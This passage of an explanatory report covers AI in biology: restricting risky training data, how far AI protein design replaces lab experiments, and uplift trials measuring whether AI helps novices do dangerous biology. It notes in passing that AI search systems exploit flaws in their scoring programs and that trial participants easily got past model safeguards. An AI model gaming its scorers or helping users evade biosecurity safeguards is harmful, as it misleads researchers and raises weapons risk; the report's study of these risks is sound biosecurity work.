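Some developers already leave such data out. The makers of Evo 2, a large AI model trained on DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers then trained the published model further on this kind of data and recovered a modest part of the missing ability. Chan and colleagues conclude that filtering is not enough by itself. They want developers to check where their training data comes from, sort it by risk and leave out selected items. They also want access to the most capable models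 to depend on the need a user can show. The Evo 2 result suggests why some people want to restrict the data itself, since leaving it out of one model does little good if anyone can add it through further training.

In early 2026 a group of biosecurity researchers proposed in the journal *Science* that governments grade biological data by risk, much as laboratories have biosafety levels. Nearly all data would stay open. Only approved researchers could use the most sensitive new data, and only inside secure computing systems.

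One objection is that restrictions would hurt the people trying to prevent disease. During the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists used AI models trained on protein data to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. They needed data on dangerous viruses because of the danger those viruses posed. An approval process that took weeks would be tolerable in a normal year but very harmful during an outbreak. Large institutions could also handle the paperwork more easily than small ones or laboratories in poorer countries. Keeping the most restricted grade of data narrow and approving access quickly would address much of this objection, provided that officials resisted adding to that grade.

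Feasibility is the harder problem. Data that is already public has been copied all over the world and cannot be recalled, just as the FBI could not recover Lee's tapes, so the proposal concentrates on new data. Somebody would have to decide which new data is dangerous, perhaps before anyone has trained a model on it, and Chan and colleagues note that there are still no agreed boundaries around the most worrying abilities. Rules in one country would also cover only part of the field. One survey they cite found 1,107 AI tools for biology across 76 countries. Researchers examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5 per cent of those they judged potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

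These objections are strongest for genetic sequences, which are plentiful and fairly cheap to produce again. They are weaker for new measurements that took a specialised laboratory years to make. Anyone without access to those measurements would have to repeat the experiments, much as a country without test records would have to carry out tests.

Researchers can sometimes use restricted data without receiving a copy. A system called SecureDNA lets companies that make DNA to order check a customer's request against a database of hazards, without revealing the request or the database to the other side. Researchers could similarly train an AI model inside a secure facility, but they would usually want to take the finished model away. Its weights may contain some information from the restricted data, so the facility would also have to decide who could have them.

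## How much laboratory work can AI replace?

AI can now replace much of the trial and error in some kinds of biology, but researchers still have to test what it produces. How much work it saves depends on how it is used. It may predict a result accurately enough that nobody needs to run the experiment. It may choose which experiments are worth running, so the laboratory runs fewer. Or it may control a robot, which saves labour but doesn't reduce the number of experiments. Claims about AI replacing laboratories often don't distinguish between these uses.

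Scientists call physical work with real biological or chemical materials wet-lab work, and describe work done entirely on a computer as in silico.

### Predictions that replace an experiment

Predicting protein structure is the clearest success. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory could take months or years. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, and its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Many researchers now use the predicted structure without measuring the real one.

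*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic in which the company's AI model, Claude, designed small proteins meant to stick to chosen targets. Two outside laboratories tested whether 1,320 of them did. Nobody measured the structure of any design, so the researchers relied on predictions of how each one sits on its target, but they still used laboratory tests to find out whether the designs worked.

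Predicting what a protein does is less reliable than predicting its structure. *ProCyon* (Queen, Calef and Zitnik, 2024) described structure prediction as far advanced but predicting a protein's role in the body as an open challenge. Modelling a whole cell is harder still. Biohub, a research organisation, has a $500 million programme that aims to build predictive models of cells, then of disease and eventually of the body, according to the podcast Latent.Space. Chan and colleagues report that sequences generated by the DNA model Evo 2 do not adequately reproduce the large-scale organisation of natural genomes.

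Toxicity prediction is useful mainly for rejecting bad candidates early. Whether a drug is poisonous depends on the dose, the organ and what the body turns the drug into, so a model given only the molecule's structure lacks much of the relevant information. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate drugs are toxic and a model catches 90 per cent of them. Five toxic drugs remain, and researchers have to find them by experiment before they harm patients. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out some animal tests, starting with antibody drugs. It named AI models of toxicity and tests on laboratory-grown human tissue among the replacements, but it did not propose to skip trials in people.

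*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) recommends using simulations as filters rather than as like-for-like replacements for experiments. This is a cautious position, since Google DeepMind has much to gain from arguing that simulations can replace experiments.

### Choosing which proteins to make

A binder is a protein that sticks to a chosen target, and many medicines begin as one. To design a binder, researchers choose a spot on the target, generate shapes that might fit it, and find amino acid sequences that should fold into those shapes. They rank the candidates with prediction software and make only the best. Early projects had to screen 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders, while recent ones need to screen only tens to hundreds.

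Until recently this work required specialised AI models and experts who knew how to combine them. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could do part of it by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins, with the intended binding sites marked, and designed shapes to fit them. A specialised model then supplied the sequences, and others helped select the candidates. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the designs and detected binding in 35 (10.9 per cent), including at least one for every target.

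That is lower than the rates reported for specialised models. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a widely used design model, reported a 19 per cent success rate for 95 designs. The news report also argues that specialised models still handle the steps that decide success, from sequence to final selection. *One shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) claims success rates of 10 to 100 per cent. By comparison, 27 per cent of Claude's designs bound.

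These figures cannot be used to rank the teams. A team will report a higher rate if it discards more weak candidates before the laboratory stage, has easier targets, or defines binding more loosely. OpenAI made the first and last of these points in its own defence, and they are fair. The two laboratories that tested Claude's designs used different criteria, so Anthropic had to relabel one set of results from the raw measurements. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *ProtDBench* that in silico scores are also difficult to compare across studies, because each team evaluates its designs in its own way.

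A comparison on a single target is more informative. In an open competition to design binders for the protein RBX1, 9 of 245 designs bound, or about 4 per cent. Of Claude's 90 designs, 28 bound, or 31 per cent, and the best bound about twelve times as tightly as the winning entry when a laboratory measured them side by side. Claude's reading material included reports from the competition's organiser, so it may have started with lessons that the entrants lacked. It also relied entirely on specialised open-source models for the design work, and on a prompt of about 16,000 words that set out how an expert runs such a project, but it made every design decision itself.

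Of the designs that Claude ranked first for each target, 49 per cent bound to it, compared with 27 per cent of designs overall. The rankings were therefore informative, but a laboratory that skipped the test and trusted Claude's first choice would have been wrong about half the time. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, an analysis of 3,766 tested designs, also found that computed scores help researchers choose what to test, though their accuracy varies by target. *Beyond Structure and Affinity*, which reanalysed the results of two design competitions, reports that most designs still fail, and that scores based on structure and predicted binding strength do not reliably show which ones will succeed.

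### What a higher success rate saves

Suppose a laboratory wants at least one protein that binds, and each protein it makes binds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n proteins fail is (1 − p)^n. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, (1 − p)^n must be at most 0.05, so the laboratory must make ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) proteins, rounded up.

| Chance that each attempt succeeds | Attempts needed |
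|---|---|
| 1 per cent (an invented baseline) | 299 |
| 11 per cent (about OpenAI's rate) | 26 |
| 27 per cent (Claude's rate) | 10 |
| 95 per cent | 1 |

The 1 per cent baseline is invented but plausible. *Latent-X* (2025), a company's paper on its own design model, puts the success rate of traditional screening below 1 per cent. Raising the success rate from 1 per cent to 11 per cent removes 273 of the 299 attempts, or 91 per cent. Raising it further to 27 per cent removes only 16 more. The number of attempts never reaches zero, because even at a 95 per cent success rate somebody has to make the protein and check that it works.

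Real attempts are not independent, and an average success rate can mislead a laboratory planning for a particular target. *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* (羅, 2026) breaks down OpenAI's 35 successes by target as 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1. If OpenAI divided its designs about equally, each target had about 64, and success rates ranged from 28 per cent to 1.6 per cent. A laboratory that planned 26 attempts on the hardest target would have had about a one-in-three chance of success, and would have needed about 190 attempts to reach 95 per cent, although a rate based on one success is very uncertain. For one of the 15 targets with usable results, none of Claude's designs bound, and more designs of the same kind might never have worked.

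Binding is also only an early step towards a medicine. As 羅 notes, nobody has yet tested whether OpenAI's proteins bind only to their targets, stay stable, have the intended biological effect, or are safe and effective as treatments. These tests all require further experiments, and testing safety and effectiveness as treatments requires patients. If a drug project spends a tenth of its budget on finding a binder, removing 91 per cent of that work saves about 9 per cent of the total.

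The history of drug development suggests this worry is realistic. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion to bring a new drug to market, and note that the inflation-adjusted cost of an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years despite advances in computational design. Better early searches for drug candidates have not made the later stages cheaper, and clinical trials are a major reason.

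### Better procedures and robot hands

AI can also improve how people carry out experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a study with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 proposed changes to a common procedure for joining pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria. Scientists tried each batch of proposals and uploaded the results, which the model used to propose the next batch. The scientists gave the model no scientific advice. The study used a harmless test system, partly because OpenAI wanted to learn what such abilities might mean for biosecurity.

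After five rounds and 44 variants of the joining step, plus 13 variants of a later step, the best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. Most of the gain came from a simple change in how the scientists handled the bacteria, which by itself gave a 36-fold increase. The new chemistry for joining DNA, which OpenAI considers the more original idea, gave a 2.6-fold increase. OpenAI doesn't expect the new chemistry to replace the standard method for most purposes.

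GPT-5 learned from experiments and suggested better ones here, but it did not replace any. Its early results also needed checking, because the scientists measured each variant only once in the first screen. When they retested the eight best joining reactions, many of the gains shrank. This is normal, because the highest of 44 noisy measurements is usually high partly by luck. But a model that learns from unrepeated measurements can keep proposing variations of a lucky result, and OpenAI suspects that this happened with one family of reactions.

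The task also suited the method because each round of joining reactions took a day or two, successes were easy to count, and the ingredients were known.

The same study tested a robot that could turn written instructions in plain English into movements. When the robot ran both the standard procedure and an improved one, the improved one did 2.13 times as well, close to the 2.39 that human scientists had measured. Yet the robot produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the scientists did. Its results can still show which of two procedures is better, as long as it loses the same share of the product each time, but it would be a poor substitute for a technician if the laboratory needed the product.

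Other machines have done better on particular tasks. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a system that combines AI models with a two-armed robot. BioMARS wrote its own procedures for growing cells, carried them out and detected mistakes, and its results were comparable to those of manual work. Their review also covers Coscientist, which used an older OpenAI model to plan chemical reactions and run them on automated equipment.

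A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that runs experiments customers order remotely and sends them the data. Contract laboratories offer much the same service, whether machines or people do the work. Claude's designs went as a list of sequences to two contract laboratories, Adaptyv Bio in Switzerland and Twist Bioscience in California. Anthropic didn't need its own laboratory for the measurements, but the two companies still had to carry out every experiment. An outside company also saw each order, so regulators could put safeguards at that step.

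Automation and better selection of experiments could increase the total amount of laboratory work. Tomašev and colleagues argue that when AI can generate new hypotheses with almost no effort, laboratory testing becomes the bottleneck. If each project needs a tenth as many experiments but AI lets researchers start twenty times as many projects, laboratories will have to run twice as many experiments.

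### Why biology is harder to predict than a bridge

Biologists often have neither the good equations that the footbridge engineer had nor the long record of full tests that weapons scientists had. They have no set of equations that predicts how a living cell will respond to a new protein, and they do not know all the cell's parts. Queen and colleagues say that about a fifth of human proteins remain uncharacterised.

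The data are also lopsided. About 95 per cent of life-science publications concern some 5,000 well-studied proteins, so a model learns a great deal about those and little about the rest. Researchers are less likely to publish failures than successes, but a model needs both to learn what separates success from failure. Anthropic released the results for all 1,320 designs, including the failures, which makes its data more useful than the successes alone would be.

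The greatest difficulty may be that a protein can behave differently in a test tube, a cell and an animal, whereas a steel beam has nearly the same stiffness in the workshop as in the bridge. Adaptyv Bio could not get 61 of Claude's designs to form in its system. A sixteenth target clumped together under test conditions, so the 120 designs made for it gave no usable results. Twist tested 233 binders against the mouse version of their target, and 130 bound it. Matching the mouse protein was only a secondary aim, but it matters because researchers usually test a medicine in animals before people.

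A model is not always most reliable close to what is already known. In a second set of tests, GPT-6.2 rewrote the sequences of existing binders, and the laboratory checked whether they still worked.

| Target | Median change from the original sequence | Designs that still bound |
|---|---|---|
| VEGF-A | 50 per cent | 26 of 42 (62 per cent) |
| MDM2 | 43 per cent | 75 of 88 (85 per cent) |
| PD-1 | 15 per cent | 8 of 59 (14 per cent) |

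The binders for PD-1 had the fewest altered amino acids but failed most often. Three targets prove little, and the original PD-1 binder may simply have tolerated fewer changes. But nobody could have predicted that tolerance from the number of changes. The National Academies wanted a measure of how close a new warhead was to a tested one. Biologists need a similar measure for proteins, and counting altered amino acids will not provide it.

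### The case for learning without a theory

One could reply that AlphaFold's developers did not have a complete theory of protein folding either. The model learned from many sequences with known structures, and it picked up patterns that nobody had managed to write down as equations. On this view, biology's lack of a complete theory is a problem for traditional simulation codes but much less of one for models that learn from data.

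Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, argued on Latent.Space that biological models may improve with scale, as language models have. Biohub's latest protein models draw on 6.8 billion proteins. The podcast calls this idea a "bitter lesson" for biology, after the AI research term for the finding that more data and computing tend to beat expert knowledge built in by hand. The fall from tens of thousands of designs per project to tens strongly supports it.

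Automated experiments strengthen the argument because they can supply the missing data. A laboratory that tests a thousand designs gives the next model a thousand new examples in the region where predictions were uncertain. Anthropic budgeted $10,000 of computing for each single-target project, which took 24 hours, so the design stage no longer slows this process much.

General-purpose models are also catching up with specialised ones, at least on computer tests. On a benchmark for building proteins around a required feature, 43.7 per cent of the designs from OpenAI's latest internal model met the criteria, against 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. But OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, an earlier account of a specialised protein model, called in silico evaluations "often of limited value" because better scores may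 not mean greater usefulness in the real world. Specialised models are advancing too. *RFD4-Proteina*, from the Institute for Protein Design and NVIDIA, extends design to combinations of proteins with sugars, DNA and RNA, and its developers still followed their computer benchmarks with wet-lab tests.

The case for learned models is convincing where a laboratory can measure what matters quickly and cheaply, as it can for binding. The case is much weaker for a drug's effects over several years, because a faster robot cannot make a disease progress faster or find more volunteers for a trial. Old medical records could fill part of the gap, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that these records mostly show what happened under past conditions and cannot be used to reliably predict the effect of something new without further assumptions.

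A second weakness appears when an AI system searches for designs that score well in a simulation. Such systems are good at finding flaws in whatever scores them, as the same paper warns. Suppose a scoring program wrongly gives top marks to one bad design in a thousand. A chemist who tries twenty designs will probably not encounter one, but a system that searches a million will find about a thousand and put them at the top of its list. The more designs a system searches, the more its developers need real experiments to catch the errors. Using several different prediction programs, as Claude did, helps only if they don't share a flaw.

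### What assessments say about dangerous uses

Scientific assessments find a similar pattern in work that could cause harm. Chan and colleagues conclude from the published evidence that AI helps more with digital tasks than with physical ones, and that the need for tacit knowledge and the difficulty of laboratory work remain substantial barriers. They also distinguish three achievements that news reports tend to merge: predicting a protein's structure, designing a protein that works, and producing a living organism with particular properties. Success at the first two doesn't show that AI can do the third.

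According to one source, no published study as of 2026 had shown an AI system designing a new human pathogen that a laboratory then confirmed. This is only partly reassuring, because responsible scientists would not attempt such a study, and anyone who did would be unlikely to publish it. The lack of a published demonstration is therefore weaker evidence that AI cannot design a pathogen than it would be that AI cannot design a new medicine.

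Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) judged in an October update to the *International AI Safety Report*, prepared with advisers from 30 countries, that AI systems complemented human researchers and did not replace them. That judgment soon became outdated for computer work, since Claude ran whole design projects alone less than a year later. It has held up better for laboratory work, where people still carried out or supervised the experiments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also reported that several leading developers had added safeguards to their newest models as a precaution against misuse in biology and other dangerous fields.

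Experts disagree about how long the physical barrier will last. Chan and colleagues cite one analysis concluding that it is overstated, since current models can give accurate practical guidance as well as facts. Accurate guidance would make failed attempts less common, but a user would still need to find out which attempts had failed. A legitimate laboratory can do this by testing openly, repeating the test and paying a contractor to check. Someone working in secret has fewer ways to find out, and a prediction that is right only a quarter or half of the time is much less useful to someone who cannot check it.

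## What have trials of AI assistance found?

In the largest public laboratory trial, AI systems from mid-2025 did not make beginners significantly more likely to finish a demanding set of biology tasks. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Beginners gained much more from similar systems on tasks done entirely on a computer. Models have improved a lot since then, but most of the newer evidence about people using them comes from small exercises run by the developers.

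### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial compares people who have AI with people who do not. Researchers assign participants to the groups at random, so neither group is likely to have many more talented or determined people. The group without AI can normally use the internet, because people could still read papers and watch videos without AI. If 30 of 100 people finish a task with AI and 20 of 100 finish with the internet alone, the uplift is 10 percentage points.

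The choice of task matters just as much. Researchers can ask participants to answer questions, write a plan or do physical work in a wet lab. Questions are the cheapest, and developers can put them to an AI model without human participants. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR, a research group that tests AI systems. But concluding from this that a beginner with o3 could do the laboratory work is an extrapolation, which only a laboratory trial can check.

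The first trials tested planning and knowledge. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of 100 people using GPT-4 and an exercise by RAND, an American research organisation. Neither found a significant benefit from AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, listed such a trial only for Anthropic. Each group in that trial had 8 to 10 people, who spent up to two days on a written plan.

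### 153 novices in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people took part, 77 with AI and 76 with the internet alone. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) No participant had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, but about four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological fields.

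All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The researchers blocked AI on the other group's devices.

For each of five tasks, participants received a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a stock list that included materials they did not need, but no instructions, so they had to teach themselves. They could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together represent skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, so they could not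 later switch to one that gave a more favorable result.

Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives these success rates:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
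| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about three times in four (P = 0.759).

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (80 per cent against 63 per cent). That result needs some caution because it is one of several comparisons and leaves out everyone who dropped out.

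The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last one in assembling DNA. AI seems to have helped people start and get further, but not to have helped many more of them finish.

### Why nine completions settle so little

The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its completion rate would have been 7.8 per cent, higher than the 6.6 per cent in the group without AI.

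The completions also seem to have come from a few unusually able people. In the internet group, 18 per cent succeeded at assembling DNA and 12 per cent at producing the virus. If those successes had been unrelated, one or two people would have managed both, yet five completed all three core tasks. Random assignment spreads able people evenly when there are many of them, but with only about nine, it could easily have put six in one group and three in the other.

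Hong and colleagues expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, and 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. At the much lower completion rate they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent.

The researchers then combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure. Still, mid-2025 models most likely gave novices a modest benefit, and probably not a large one.

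That was less than most specialists had expected. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the result, of whom 47 were experts in biosecurity or virology and 30 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12 per cent would finish without AI and 27 per cent with it. The virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

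The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very damaging disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent once they knew the trial's result. A small change seems right, given the wide confidence interval.

### Lack of skill or bad advice?

The obvious explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, since text is a poor way to teach how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample clean. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. But people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use might not have helped.

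In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report another cause, which is that the models often gave wrong advice. They and colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Before assembling DNA by hand, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 people made choices that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

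The success rate at the physical stage may therefore have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), rather than the 21 per cent (12 of 56) implied by the original count. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen well and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 of the 77 would have assembled the DNA, or 32 per cent instead of 16. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well may also have been better at the physical work. Of the 29 who chose well, 17 still failed, so most of them needed more than good advice about what to use.

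Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The trial's result may therefore already be out of date for the part of the work done on a screen. It is harder to tell how out of date it is for the physical part.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, ran a much smaller trial with an older model, OpenAI's o1 (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025). The researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Five could use o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet.

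Three members of the AI group and one member of the other group finished on the first attempt. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in four. A second attempt brought the AI group's total to four. The paper gives the other group's total as three, but the results it reports for each attempt add up to two. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, so the totals overstate what either group could have done without that help.

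In an early version of the study, volunteers used a ChatGPT model that worked with video and sound. The researchers observed that its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The problem went away with o1, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that future trials should use tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, and should focus on how AI helps rather than on statistical significance. But when hardly anyone in either group finishes a task, as in the Cambridge trial, researchers can detect only a very large effect. The second recommendation is partly right, because close observation can explain why people fail, as it did through the notebooks. But researchers needed a large comparison to show that the experts' forecasts were too high.

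### Why novices gained more on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that involved no physical work. Accuracy was about 5 per cent for people with the internet alone and just over 17 per cent for those with AI, or about 3.4 times as high. The paper reported that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. When success is rare, an odds ratio is close to the ratio of accuracies but somewhat larger.

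*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post about the study, objects that 17 per cent is still a low level of competence, but the problems were hard for everyone. On one set of virology questions, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, novices without it 5 per cent, and experts without it 22 per cent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may make the novices look better by comparison, so the gap between the two groups of novices is more convincing.

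| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 | 57 |
| AI models | Mid-2025, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Largely the same |
| Time | 156 hours in all | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks |
| Work | Physical, with some planning | Answers, designs and computer code |
| Main measure | Completing three tasks | Accuracy of answers |

The large difference in uplift between the two studies can't be due to the models, because the novices in both used much the same ones. A shortage of time doesn't explain it either, because the laboratory participants had far more time than those in the other study. A long trial may even reduce the measured benefit of AI, because the comparison group has time to learn the same things from videos and papers.

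The difference in measures explains part of the gap. The main laboratory measure counted someone who succeeded at two of the three core tasks as a failure, whereas accuracy on hundreds of separate answers can reveal a small improvement. But the gap remains when the measures are more alike. Among the laboratory tasks, AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where the odds ratio was about 1.8, less than half of 4.16.

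The task is therefore the most likely main cause. In one long exercise, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the most important published paper on the problem. The group with AI scored 53 per cent and the other group 58, so AI's advantage disappeared. The researchers think the paper turned a search for information into a reading exercise. They had left out part of the instructions by mistake, so the result is only suggestive. But it fits the idea that AI helps novices most with finding and applying what has already been written down.

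Many of the laboratory novices went wrong at a step they could do on a computer, so physical work isn't the whole explanation. A laboratory procedure also requires several correct decisions in a row. Someone who gets each of three decisions right half the time will get all three right only one time in eight. Advice that looks good on a test of separate questions may therefore still lead most users to a failed experiment.

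The AI models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Practice and easier software could increase uplift even if the models stopped improving. Nearly 90 per cent of the novices with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Developers have since strengthened those safeguards, so this finding, too, is specific to mid-2025.

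### Are novices the wrong people to test?

Some critics argue that trials should test experts first, because trained people know what to ask, can spot a wrong answer, and already have much of the manual skill that the novices lacked. If they are right, AI could help experts do something dangerous well before a trial with novices detected any change. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

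One reply is that among people who want to cause mass harm, however few, far more lack biological training than have it, so a modest increase in what novices can do could matter more than a larger increase in what experts can do. This is a good reason to keep testing novices, but their results can't substitute for trials of experts, because a model could save a trained scientist months of work while leaving a beginner stuck at the first physical step.

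Trials with experts are also harder to run. Experts vary more than novices, from recent graduates to scientists with twenty years of practice, so researchers need more participants or have to compare each expert's work with and without AI. An expert might finish the task even without AI, in which case the useful measure is time saved. If a trial tests whether AI helps experts invent something new, researchers have no standard answer to score against. METR wants work on designing expert trials to begin now.

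Ordinary science offers a little indirect evidence. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Trained people also seem to gain more from AI in computer work than in lab work.

Others think the risk from less experienced users is already serious. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) used examples to argue that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The laboratory trial does not refute their argument, because its participants were students paid by the hour rather than people motivated by a cause. But it shows that a model's good answers are weak evidence that its user will succeed.

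### What developers report about newer models

The models in these trials are now more than a year old, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Developers' own assessments partly fill the gap. They usually appear in a system card, the document a company releases with a new model to describe its abilities and risks.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported two trials with Claude Mythos Preview. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the system card, says that participants who wrote a laboratory procedure with the model's help averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete procedure. The drop in errors is good evidence that written plans were improving, but nobody carried out the plans.

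By September the company had reached a more worrying judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, placed that model in the same category. Anthropic thought Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gave unskilled people limited help, but was unsure how much it might speed up the work of people with expertise.

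The first of these judgements goes well beyond what the 2025 trial found for beginners. Both may be right, because the models are newer and people with basic training are not complete novices. But Anthropic reached its judgement without a published laboratory trial of the new model. It also has reason to be cautious, since missing a real danger would be worse than adding unnecessary safeguards. *MCNAIR's Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, urged the company to run larger evaluations with people and commission independent ones.

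In November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and described an exercise in which teams of experts had 16 hours, or two eight-hour working days, to work on one of two research problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days. The estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of the 16 participants on each problem, 13 on one and 14 on the other thought they could not have finished in time without the model.

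Those figures suggest a large saving for experts, but they are opinions about what would have happened without AI. A comparison with an internet-only group would have measured the saving. People can misjudge such things badly, as the forecasters did in 2025. The graders were unimpressed by the plans, and no plan has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which technical details mattered and how new an idea was.

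OpenAI has published less about how people perform with AI assistance. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes only tests of the model by itself. In one, the model predicted the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments, and in another it worked through a simulated laboratory project. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, covers 100 routine tasks in reading laboratory data, without human participants. Such tests bear on one weakness of the 2025 models, their mistakes in technical advice, but can't measure what a person would do with better advice.

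### Can trials keep up?

The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which AI companies released four leading models. A company that releases a model within weeks of finishing it cannot wait for a trial that long. METR published these figures in an account by one of the trial's organisers, who thinks a shortage of people able to run such studies is a bigger obstacle than money. For comparison, LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology test questions, cost $2.9 million.

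A trial large enough to give a clear answer would cost more. If 6.6 per cent of people finish without AI, researchers would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is more than three times as many as in the 2025 trial. At the same cost per person, the trial would cost about $6 million, though the actual cost should be lower because most of the costs are fixed. Easier tasks would also help, since more people would finish.

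The organiser proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, with several models in each, to check whether the cheaper tests still predict what people can do. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7 per cent of an AI group to finish in a repeat with 2026 models, barely more than the internet group managed in 2025. That forecast now looks low, because many of the earlier failures began with wrong advice on points that newer models get right.

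Regular trials would suit models that a developer still hosts, because the developer can tighten the safeguards if a trial finds more uplift than expected. For a model with published weights, results that arrive six months after release would be too late for the developer to do this.

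## What does this history imply for governing AI?

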